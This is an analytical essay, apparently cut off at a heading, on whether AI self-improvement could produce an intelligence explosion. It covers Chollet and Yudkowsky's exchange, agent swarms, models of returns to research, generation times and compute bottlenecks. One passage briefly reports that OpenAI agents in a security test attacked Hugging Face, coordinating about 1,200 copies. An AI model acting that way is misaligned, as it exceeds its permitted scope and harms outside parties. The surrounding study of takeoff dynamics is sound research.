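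Chollet put his view differently in a later post, describing intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that raising it is like making a ball rounder. Towell quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and mostly rejects it. Even if Chollet is right, the bound limits only how efficiently a mind learns from experience. A machine could still have far more experience, memory and speed than any person.

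The essay also claims that what individuals achieve depends on their surroundings. Children who grow up without human culture do not acquire language, and Chollet calls a smart human raised in the jungle "but a hairless ape". People with very high IQs do not take over the world. He infers that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

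Yudkowsky answers that the range of human ability is too narrow to support this. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for evolution to build on, so complex mental machinery has to be much the same in everyone. John von Neumann did not have a brain a hundred times larger than other people's. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games, played against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about go.

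He is right that the lives of geniuses reveal little about what a much larger or faster mind could do, but AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than he suggests. The rules of go specify the game completely, so the program could play millions of games inside a computer and find out immediately who had won each. Biologists studying how cells age, Kelly's example, have no such simulator. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture where it can easily generate its own experience. Programming and formal mathematics come close to meeting that condition, but deciding which line of research to pursue does not.

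Culture has also proved easy to copy into a machine. Yudkowsky asked in 2017 whether a superhuman AI could "eat the Internet", which now fairly describes how companies train language models. Even if an AI system depends on culture as much as Chollet says, it could still absorb most of that culture in a single training run, whereas a person needs twenty years.

Chollet's third claim, which matters most for the gradual view, is that civilisation is already the system that improves itself. Billions of people, with their books, computers and institutions, may together build a superhuman AI, but no one person could, and he thinks no single AI could build a better one either. This process has been going on for a long time, and he says its progress has been roughly linear because other parts of the system act as bottlenecks.

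Yudkowsky replies that bottlenecks do not always make growth linear, since world GDP has grown exponentially. He adds that feedback loops run at very different speeds, and that the neutron chain reaction in an atomic bomb is also a feedback loop. He then imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who have only ordinary computers for their experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50.

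This exchange is more evenly balanced. Chollet is wrong that complex systems cannot grow exponentially, but exponential growth is not necessarily explosive. An economy that grows by 3 per cent every year is growing exponentially, yet its growth rate never rises. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, and he blames human bureaucracy. Economists would instead blame falling research productivity, which machines would face too. Yudkowsky's 50-fold speedup is only a guess, and it already assumes that bottlenecks absorb 95 per cent of the extra speed. Still, almost anyone would call 50 years of AI progress in one year an explosion. For Chollet's conclusion to hold, bottlenecks would have to absorb nearly all of the remaining speed as well, and his essay gives no reason to think they would.

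### Humans and other apes

Yudkowsky repeatedly objects that Chollet's arguments would also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees, which depend on their environment too. Humans share about 95 per cent of their genetic material with chimpanzees, yet only humans build rockets. On this reading, a small change in brains produced an enormous increase in power, and a small improvement in an AI system might do the same. The research group AI Impacts includes this comparison in its review of arguments for sudden progress, but notes that the jump may have been in the returns to intelligence rather than in intelligence itself.

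Yudkowsky also notes that hominid brains kept growing for millions of years, even though brains use a lot of energy. He infers that each increase in size brought more benefit than the last, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving as well.

Others credit accumulated culture. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a *Science* essay, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, and that language then created what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet", in which knowledge builds up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, separate intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. The timing favours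 the cultural explanation, because people with brains much like today's have existed for well over 100,000 years, while farming is only about 12,000 years old and rockets that reach space are less than a century old.

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, however, because chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk. Something about human brains lets culture accumulate. The dispute is over whether this small biological change made people better at solving problems in general or mainly at learning from one another.

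If human brains are better at everything, very young children, who have absorbed little culture, should beat adult apes at problems about space, quantity and tools. If the human advantage lies in social learning, children should be ahead mainly at copying and understanding others. Small, isolated groups could provide another test. They should keep making good fishing hooks and warm coats if people can work out the designs for themselves, but gradually lose them if people rely on inherited know-how. Archaeologists can also check whether tools improved when brains grew or when populations became larger and better connected.

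The cultural explanation is less reassuring about AI than it sounds. It suggests that the human leap came when knowledge began to accumulate, and AI systems do not yet accumulate knowledge well. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay on groups of AI agents, notes that current agents struggle to absorb new knowledge from their work, and that developers compensate by giving them text files of notes. If a company solved that problem, thousands of copies could each start from what all the others had learned, and knowledge would accumulate much faster than it has among humans.

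Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* gives a better reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human leap in ability. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities could appear late and then suddenly become useful. AI companies work on useful abilities from the start, so they should find and sell the weaker versions first.

### Organisations as superhuman minds

Naam and the philosopher Magnus Vinding both argue that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of companies and other large groups. A chip manufacturer can design a processor that no individual could, and it uses its processors to design the next ones. No company has set off an intelligence explosion this way, and Naam takes this as a reason to doubt that an AI would.

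Groups of people are a poor model for groups of machines, though. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence that human minds combine poorly when they can only talk to each other. An organisation knows far more than any of its members, but its best ideas usually come from a few of them. The history of corporations is therefore weak evidence about minds that are individually better than ours or can share their thoughts directly.

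Evans and colleagues, who all work with a research team at Google, extend the idea to AI. They expect the next intelligence explosion to grow like a city, out of billions of people interacting with even more AI agents. They think the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike power is almost certainly wrong. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how those accounts served the economy, but the system he belonged to still worked. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents, with roles like judge and jury, as into the agents themselves.

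Their main experimental evidence comes from single models. In earlier work, Evans and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between different points of view while they think. Developers had not trained them to do this. The behaviour emerged when a model was rewarded only for correct answers, and strengthening the debates made the models more accurate.

This supports the claim that good reasoning is social, but it gives little support to the claim that AI will be widely distributed, because the debates take place inside one model, which one company may own. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a blog post, objects that groups can also be collectively stupid, so combining many agents does not guarantee better thinking.

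### A society inside one company

A single company could run thousands of copies of its best model and give them a shared library, a message board and tools of their own. The copies would then have much of what Chollet says an intelligent agent needs, without any outsider taking part. Yudkowsky made this point in 2017 when he wrote that it matters little whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, if it behaves coherently from the outside.

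In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, some 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages. Some agents became leaders, mostly because of the information they had come across. Many agents made decisions, but all of them came from OpenAI.

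Groups of AI agents have organised themselves without anyone designing the organisation in detail. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (One Useful Thing) that he had wrongly expected such groups to need careful construction, as a company does. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, gave up to 1,024 agents the same instructions, apart from an ID number, and let them claim their own tasks. With 128 agents, some began choosing reviewers by relevant experience and agreed on standard procedures for merging code. With 1,024, several specialised in combining other agents' work, so that one could step in when another did not respond.

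Copies of an AI may work together more easily than people do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He adds that they presumably won't leave to found a competitor, which would remove one way a company's methods spread when its staff are human.

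The plural view's claim that intelligence is social does not answer this objection, because a society of agents may be large, varied and entirely private. Whether such a society could drive an intelligence explosion depends on how much more it achieves as it grows.

### What more agents add

In autumn 2026, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly make a group faster and do much less to raise the difficulty of the problems it can solve. He contrasts this with models of an intelligence explosion. In one, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6.

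Small differences in how output is assumed to grow with the number of agents greatly change how many agents are needed to double it. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, 32 times as many if it grows as their number to the power 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if the power is 0.1. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams points to even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in agents adding at most the same fixed amount of output.

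The Microsoft experiment fits his view fairly well. Zhan and colleagues gave the agents six hours to rebuild five large programs from scratch without internet access.

| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

On pandoc, a document converter, 1,024 agents passed about 1.6 times as many tests as one agent, which means the number of tests passed grew as only the 0.07 power of the number of agents. The percentage of tests passed is a poor measure of output because the last tests are usually harder than the first and no score can exceed 100. The gain in speed was larger, since the 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the pandoc tests by the half-hour check and the single agent had not reached that level after two hours.

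Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to 10 brought the largest improvement. A team of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up when given more time.

A little statistics explains why independent attempts run into diminishing returns. Suppose many agents try the same problem separately and someone keeps the best result. If their scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

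μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. With 1,000 attempts, the best should be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a million it should be about 5.3 above. A thousand times as much work raises the gain by only 41 per cent.

Working together can raise AI agents' average score, but very large teams can do worse than smaller ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested a fairly small model on 12 long, automatically scored tasks. On the four tasks where they tried very large teams, scores fell when a single team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8 to 30 per cent. On 10 of the 12 tasks, the small teams also did better than 100 agents working alone. On a task that involved formalising a difficult mathematical theorem, the best small team scored 54.8 out of 100, against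 19.0 for the best lone agent. Teams did worse when one agent was in charge of assigning the work.

A shared discussion helps, but one large discussion seems to draw everyone towards the same approach. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found this in groups of people and in groups of language models. Trammell makes the related point that a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make their agents more varied eventually.

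Working in teams can also make AI agents perform worse. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies, using five mostly small models. The teams scored about 30 percentage points lower on average, mainly because they used up their allowance before finishing. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found that as the number of agents increased, their code output grew less than proportionally and their public messages grew more than proportionally.

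The most famous result from a large group of agents is weaker evidence for the value of numbers than it seems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *Avalon-M1* notes that human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and carried ideas between groups, and that nobody tried using a single agent. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, gave the use of many agents less than 10 per cent of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

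Speed may still matter more for self-improvement than Naam's contrast suggests. When agents finish their experiments sooner, the next model arrives earlier and is better, even though the agents themselves are no smarter. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol speed up work in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. By that estimate, 100 agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, a much better return than the benchmark scores imply. Some evidence also suggests that teams can do things lone agents can't. In a Microsoft Research and Berkeley study described by Understanding AI, teams scored higher on some tests even when single agents had plenty of time, and only a team finished one of the tasks.

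Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues that better tools allow research to be divided among more agents, but that at any moment there is a limit to how many can work usefully at once. Some experiments have steps that must be done in sequence, and agents need to avoid repeating each other's work. If the tools for dividing research improve at least as fast as the number of agents grows, an explosion can happen as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

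Hardly anyone has tested which of these cases applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

How much extra agents add also affects how far ahead one company can get. If 100 agents achieve nearly as much as 10,000, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's computing power and an equally good model would not be far behind. With Ord's figures, the leader would instead work 10 to 25 times as fast as the rival.

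## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

A self-improvement loop speeds up as long as AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Otherwise it fades.

### A model with one parameter

Let A stand for the capability of the best AI system, measured by how much research it can do in a month, and let E stand for all the research that anyone has done so far. Suppose that

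A is proportional to E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total stock of research doubles capability. If r is 0.5, doubling capability takes four times as much research. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so the amount done each month is proportional to A.

Take r = 0.7. Doubling A then requires 2^(1/0.7), or 2.69, times as much cumulative research, and each doubling takes 2.69 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI has become only twice as productive in the meantime, so the doubling takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. For any r, each doubling takes

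2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The waits get longer if r is below 1 and shorter if it is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |

At r = 1.2, the waits shrink by the same proportion each time. Infinitely many waits add up to only about 55 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite before the end of the fifth year.

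Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because developers need that long to train and test a model. This floor takes effect after six doublings, a little over 27 months in, when capability is 64 times its starting level. From then on growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year. By month 55, when capability would have been infinite without the floor, it has doubled about 15 times and risen more than 30,000-fold.

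The six-month starting point in this illustration is arbitrary, r need not stay constant, and AI systems do not yet do all the research. But the example shows how much can depend on a modest difference in r, which nobody has measured precisely.

### The time each round takes

In this model, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a definite date. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, that this comes from the form of equation that economists usually choose. They make the rate of growth proportional to a power of capability:

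dA/dt = kA^p

(Ord calls this exponent r. Here, r means the returns to research, and p = 2 − 1/r, so p exceeds one exactly when r does.) When p is above one, capability always becomes infinite at a finite date. But if the rate of growth is A × log A, capability grows as the exponential of an exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's output is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

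In practice, AI improvement comes in rounds rather than continuously, and a round can take months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Audio feedback has a similar delay. When a microphone picks up a speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

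Capability can become infinite in a limited time only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Suppose the first round takes 12 months. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 24 months. Capability can then become infinite even if each round adds less than the last, provided the total gain has no upper limit. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds also shrink towards zero, but the first hundred take more than five years and the total time has no limit. In that case, capability is still finite at any given date, however much each round adds.

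Ord accepts that self-improvement might shorten the rounds substantially, but he thinks it very unlikely that their length can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better pretraining process, the long first stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model stays the same. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases, starting with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth would then become faster than exponential as AI took over the work and the rounds got shorter. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but at a much faster rate, and it would finally level off.

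This gives the gradual view only limited support. Hardly anyone in the debate expected literal infinity, and a minimum length for each round limits how often capability improves but does not limit the size of each improvement. Ord himself warns that if research ran ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

Ord's results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognise from early data. A measure of intelligence that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after would never reach infinity if it continued in the same way, though many people would assume it was heading there. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm or exclude it without strong assumptions. The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon could become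 infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the system still learned slowly or lacked creativity. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times.

In most recent models, A stands for efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. Doubling A then means running twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

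### What the loop needs to sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out whether the present loop is strong enough to speed itself up. They are mostly economists, from METR, Epoch AI and several universities, and include Trammell. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than infinite capability, and it can hold for a while and then fail.

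Their idea is to follow a small improvement around the loop and see whether it comes back larger or smaller. Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally good models with slightly less computing power, which raises what researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Applied to the next training run, the method produces a more capable model. The better model adds to the research effort, and the extra research leads to further gains in efficiency. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

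returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has tripled every year, according to a 2024 estimate, and staff numbers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The researchers measure how capability responds to efficiency with Epoch's capability index, the ECI, and find that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

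They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong the response would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. A one per cent gain in efficiency, which adds 0.065 points, would then lead to one per cent more research and so to another one per cent gain in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

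A rough calculation suggests that the actual gain has averaged at most about 9 per cent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded. An average of 15 per cent would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

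The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and even a true fourfold gain in people's work would raise total research by less, since research also needs computing power. (The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so matching it to the 16 points is only approximate.) But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first 12 points, then from 1.5 times to four times its original level over the last four. Each of those last four points would have raised productivity by 28 per cent, well above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but it fits the survey figure as well as a steady 9 per cent does.

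The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list vary widely. If research effort triples every year and all else stays the same, these estimates give the following thresholds.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
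| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| All of AI development, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| All of AI development, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of only 9 per cent would be enough. The conclusion therefore depends partly on choosing 3× over 10×. There isn't enough data to settle that choice, because companies have published little about the computing power they have used for training since 2024.

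Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a loop could pass the threshold and then fade. If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Further gains must then come from the process that AI has not improved. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, software that already uses a chip at half its capacity can at best become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model development than with others, and that this will produce temporary "growth spurts".

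Revenue can also strengthen the loop from outside the laboratory. Better models bring in money that pays for more chips and data, which help make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this effect adds to the loop and could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself. They leave it out of their main calculation, partly because it works more slowly.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

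In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared the number of researchers with the progress they made across industries, products and firms outside AI, and found that research productivity was falling sharply everywhere they looked. Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

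In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy reviewed the debate that followed and found considerable agreement that the data show a constant research effort does not produce constant proportional gains in technology. The main dissent comes from a study by the economist Teresa Fort and her coauthors, described in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. Using more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth, they found that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per dollar. The two results may be compatible, because a count of patents does not measure how much each one improves a technology. A self-improvement loop depends on the size of the improvements, so the work of Bloom and colleagues is more relevant to it.

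Ideas can get harder to find even while r is well above one, as in the case of chips. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 1.16 times as many researchers as the last. In the simple model, each doubling of capability also doubles the amount of research, which would easily meet a requirement that rises by a factor of only 1.16. By this rough arithmetic, r for chips is nearly 5.

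Chip progress under Moore's law did not accelerate without limit, because denser chips do not design their successors. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that they might. In his toy model, which Ord describes, AI systems take over the work of sustaining Moore's law, and each doubling of chip speed makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling takes 1.16 times as much research as the last, that point comes only about nine months later. Factories, money and physical limits are much bigger obstacles to Solomonoff's loop than the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

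### Why the estimates for AI differ

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers in the field has grown. It finds that software has probably improved faster, which puts r above one. In its model, a loop in which AI does the research would then speed up.

This estimate depends on what counts as research effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year in which the number of researchers doubles. If only people count as effort, r is about 1.6. If the computing power used for experiments grows faster than the staff, including it lowers r. Cunningham and colleagues count both, but they assume that staff and computing power each tripled every year, so counting only people would leave their r at about 1. They add that research effort is probably growing much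 faster now, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months.

More importantly, the estimates describe different stages of automation. The figure of 9 per cent per ECI point applies to a period in which people still did much of the research. At full automation in the simple model, doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the amount of research, so whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on r. With an r of about 1, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues would then put the loop almost exactly on the border between the two. Their result for the present loop is therefore weak evidence about what happens once AI does nearly all the research.

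Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the move from partial to full automation. More capable systems can take over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient systems do more work on the tasks they already have. He finds that, with fixed computing power and human labour, acceleration can sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Based on recent trends, capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is right at the threshold. Acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the uncertain quantities at random. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other quantities combined. The 49 per cent mostly reflects how close the estimates are to the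 threshold and should not be read as a precise forecast.

Naam is much more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but argues that it would still face diminishing returns at every step and that a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He thinks keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain it.

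The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a milder result. With a research gain of 9 per cent per point, the loop has a strength of about 0.6 and would need to be 1.7 times stronger. Two changes would bring this result into Naam's range. The strength halves if AI has made researchers twice as productive rather than four times, and twice is the top of the range of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. If r is also 0.5 rather than 1, the strength halves again, to about 0.14, and the loop would have to be 7 times stronger. Both changes are plausible, but so are changes in the other direction. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

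The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The increasing amount of research needed for each unit of progress is not strong evidence that r is below one. A point on an index like the ECI represents a proportional gain in efficiency, and in the simple model each such gain takes more research than the last, whether r is 0.7 or 1.2. Whether r is above one depends on how fast the research needed grows compared with the amount of research that better AI can do. The economic model is better suited to making that comparison, but it relies on the same uncertain estimates of effort and progress as the others.

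### Thorstad's critique of the growth premise

Thorstad's objection is more general than any of these estimates. He argues that the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and physical limits eventually stop every kind of growth. Performance on many tasks also rises only slowly as computing power grows.

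His point about ideas holds only if r is below one. At r = 1.2, each doubling of capability takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing the research has become twice as productive, so the loop still accelerates. Diminishing returns do slow it a great deal. In the worked example, endless doublings fit into 55 months, but they would fit into 12 if research did not get harder at all. Bloom and colleagues show that research gets harder in many fields, but that alone does not show that it gets harder too quickly for AI to keep up.

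Physical limits will certainly end the growth eventually, but we can infer little from them about how far away that end is. A loop that levelled off after 15 doublings would still have changed the world without exceeding any physical limit.

Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Anyone who predicts an explosion needs r to stay above one through many doublings, far beyond any evidence available today. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with every doubling. The loop stops accelerating after five doublings, about 25 months in, with capability 32 times its starting level. If r had stayed at 1.2, capability would have reached that level after about 24 months. The two loops would look almost the same during those two years, even though the first is about to fade and the second would keep accelerating toward infinity. Ord's warning about early measurements therefore matters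 in practice, and it should make people in both camps less confident.

An r below one doesn't guarantee slow progress either. In the simple model, growth continues at any positive r, and below one only its percentage rate falls. That rate can start high if research increases suddenly. Suppose capability is doubling every six months, r is 0.7, and the arrival of AI researchers multiplies the amount of research tenfold overnight. The next doubling takes 0.6 months, and each one after that takes 1.35 times as long as the last. Growth slows from the first day, but it takes almost eight doublings, or about 16 months, to return to the old pace, and by then capability has risen about 200-fold. This example assumes that ten times as many researchers would produce ten times as much research while sharing the same computers for their experiments.

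## Compute, data and judgement as limits on AI research

Ten times as many researchers will not produce ten times as much research if they all have to wait for the same computers. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of thinking and coding and five of waiting for experiments to run. AI that does the thinking and coding ten times as fast cuts the project to five and a half days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only cut it to five days and double the speed.

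Extra AI labour may be unable to replace some inputs to research, and computing power is the best studied of these. Training data and research judgement could also hold progress back, but they are much harder to put into a formula.

### Labour and computing power

Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. The usual one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

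F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AI, with K and L measured as multiples of their starting levels. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company will use about σ per cent more computing power per unit of labour. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

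Suppose γ is 0.5, so that both inputs have equal weight, and L rises to 10 while K stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, F is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8, as in the ten-day project. At σ = 1, F is the square root of 10, or 3.2. At σ = 2, F is (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or 4.3.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

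When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps the speed of research. This can greatly shorten a forecast burst of progress. In the earlier example of a tenfold jump in research, capability rose about 200-fold before its doubling time returned to six months. If only labour rises tenfold and σ is 0.5, the next doubling takes about 3.3 months and the one after it about 8.5, so the burst ends after a single doubling.

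Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for an explosion with fixed computing power. If σ is above 1, AI labour can eventually advance research almost by itself, and the loop speeds up as long as r, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, doubling labour raises research by only 41 per cent, so r must exceed 2 for the loop to speed up. If σ is below 1, the loop can keep speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

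### What the companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. σ is above 1 if the companies' computing power per researcher grew by a larger factor than its relative price fell, and below 1 if it grew by a smaller factor.

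In the first version of their model, K is the amount of computing power and σ is 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for computing power.

The second version assumes that experiments have to get bigger as models do, so the relevant quantity is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Each of these became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

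Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it enormously. The second makes the very rough assumption that every company in every year spent a third as much on research computing as on training, as a press report said OpenAI did in 2024. The number of large experiments a company can run therefore never varies in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

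The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. Another method lowered the estimate from above 1 to 0.89. That might make little practical difference, because how far σ lies below 1 matters more than whether it does. With equal weights, the ceiling on research speed for any σ below 1 is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). At 0.89 the ceiling is roughly 300 times the starting speed, while at 0.7 it is only 5 times.

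### Cheaper experiments

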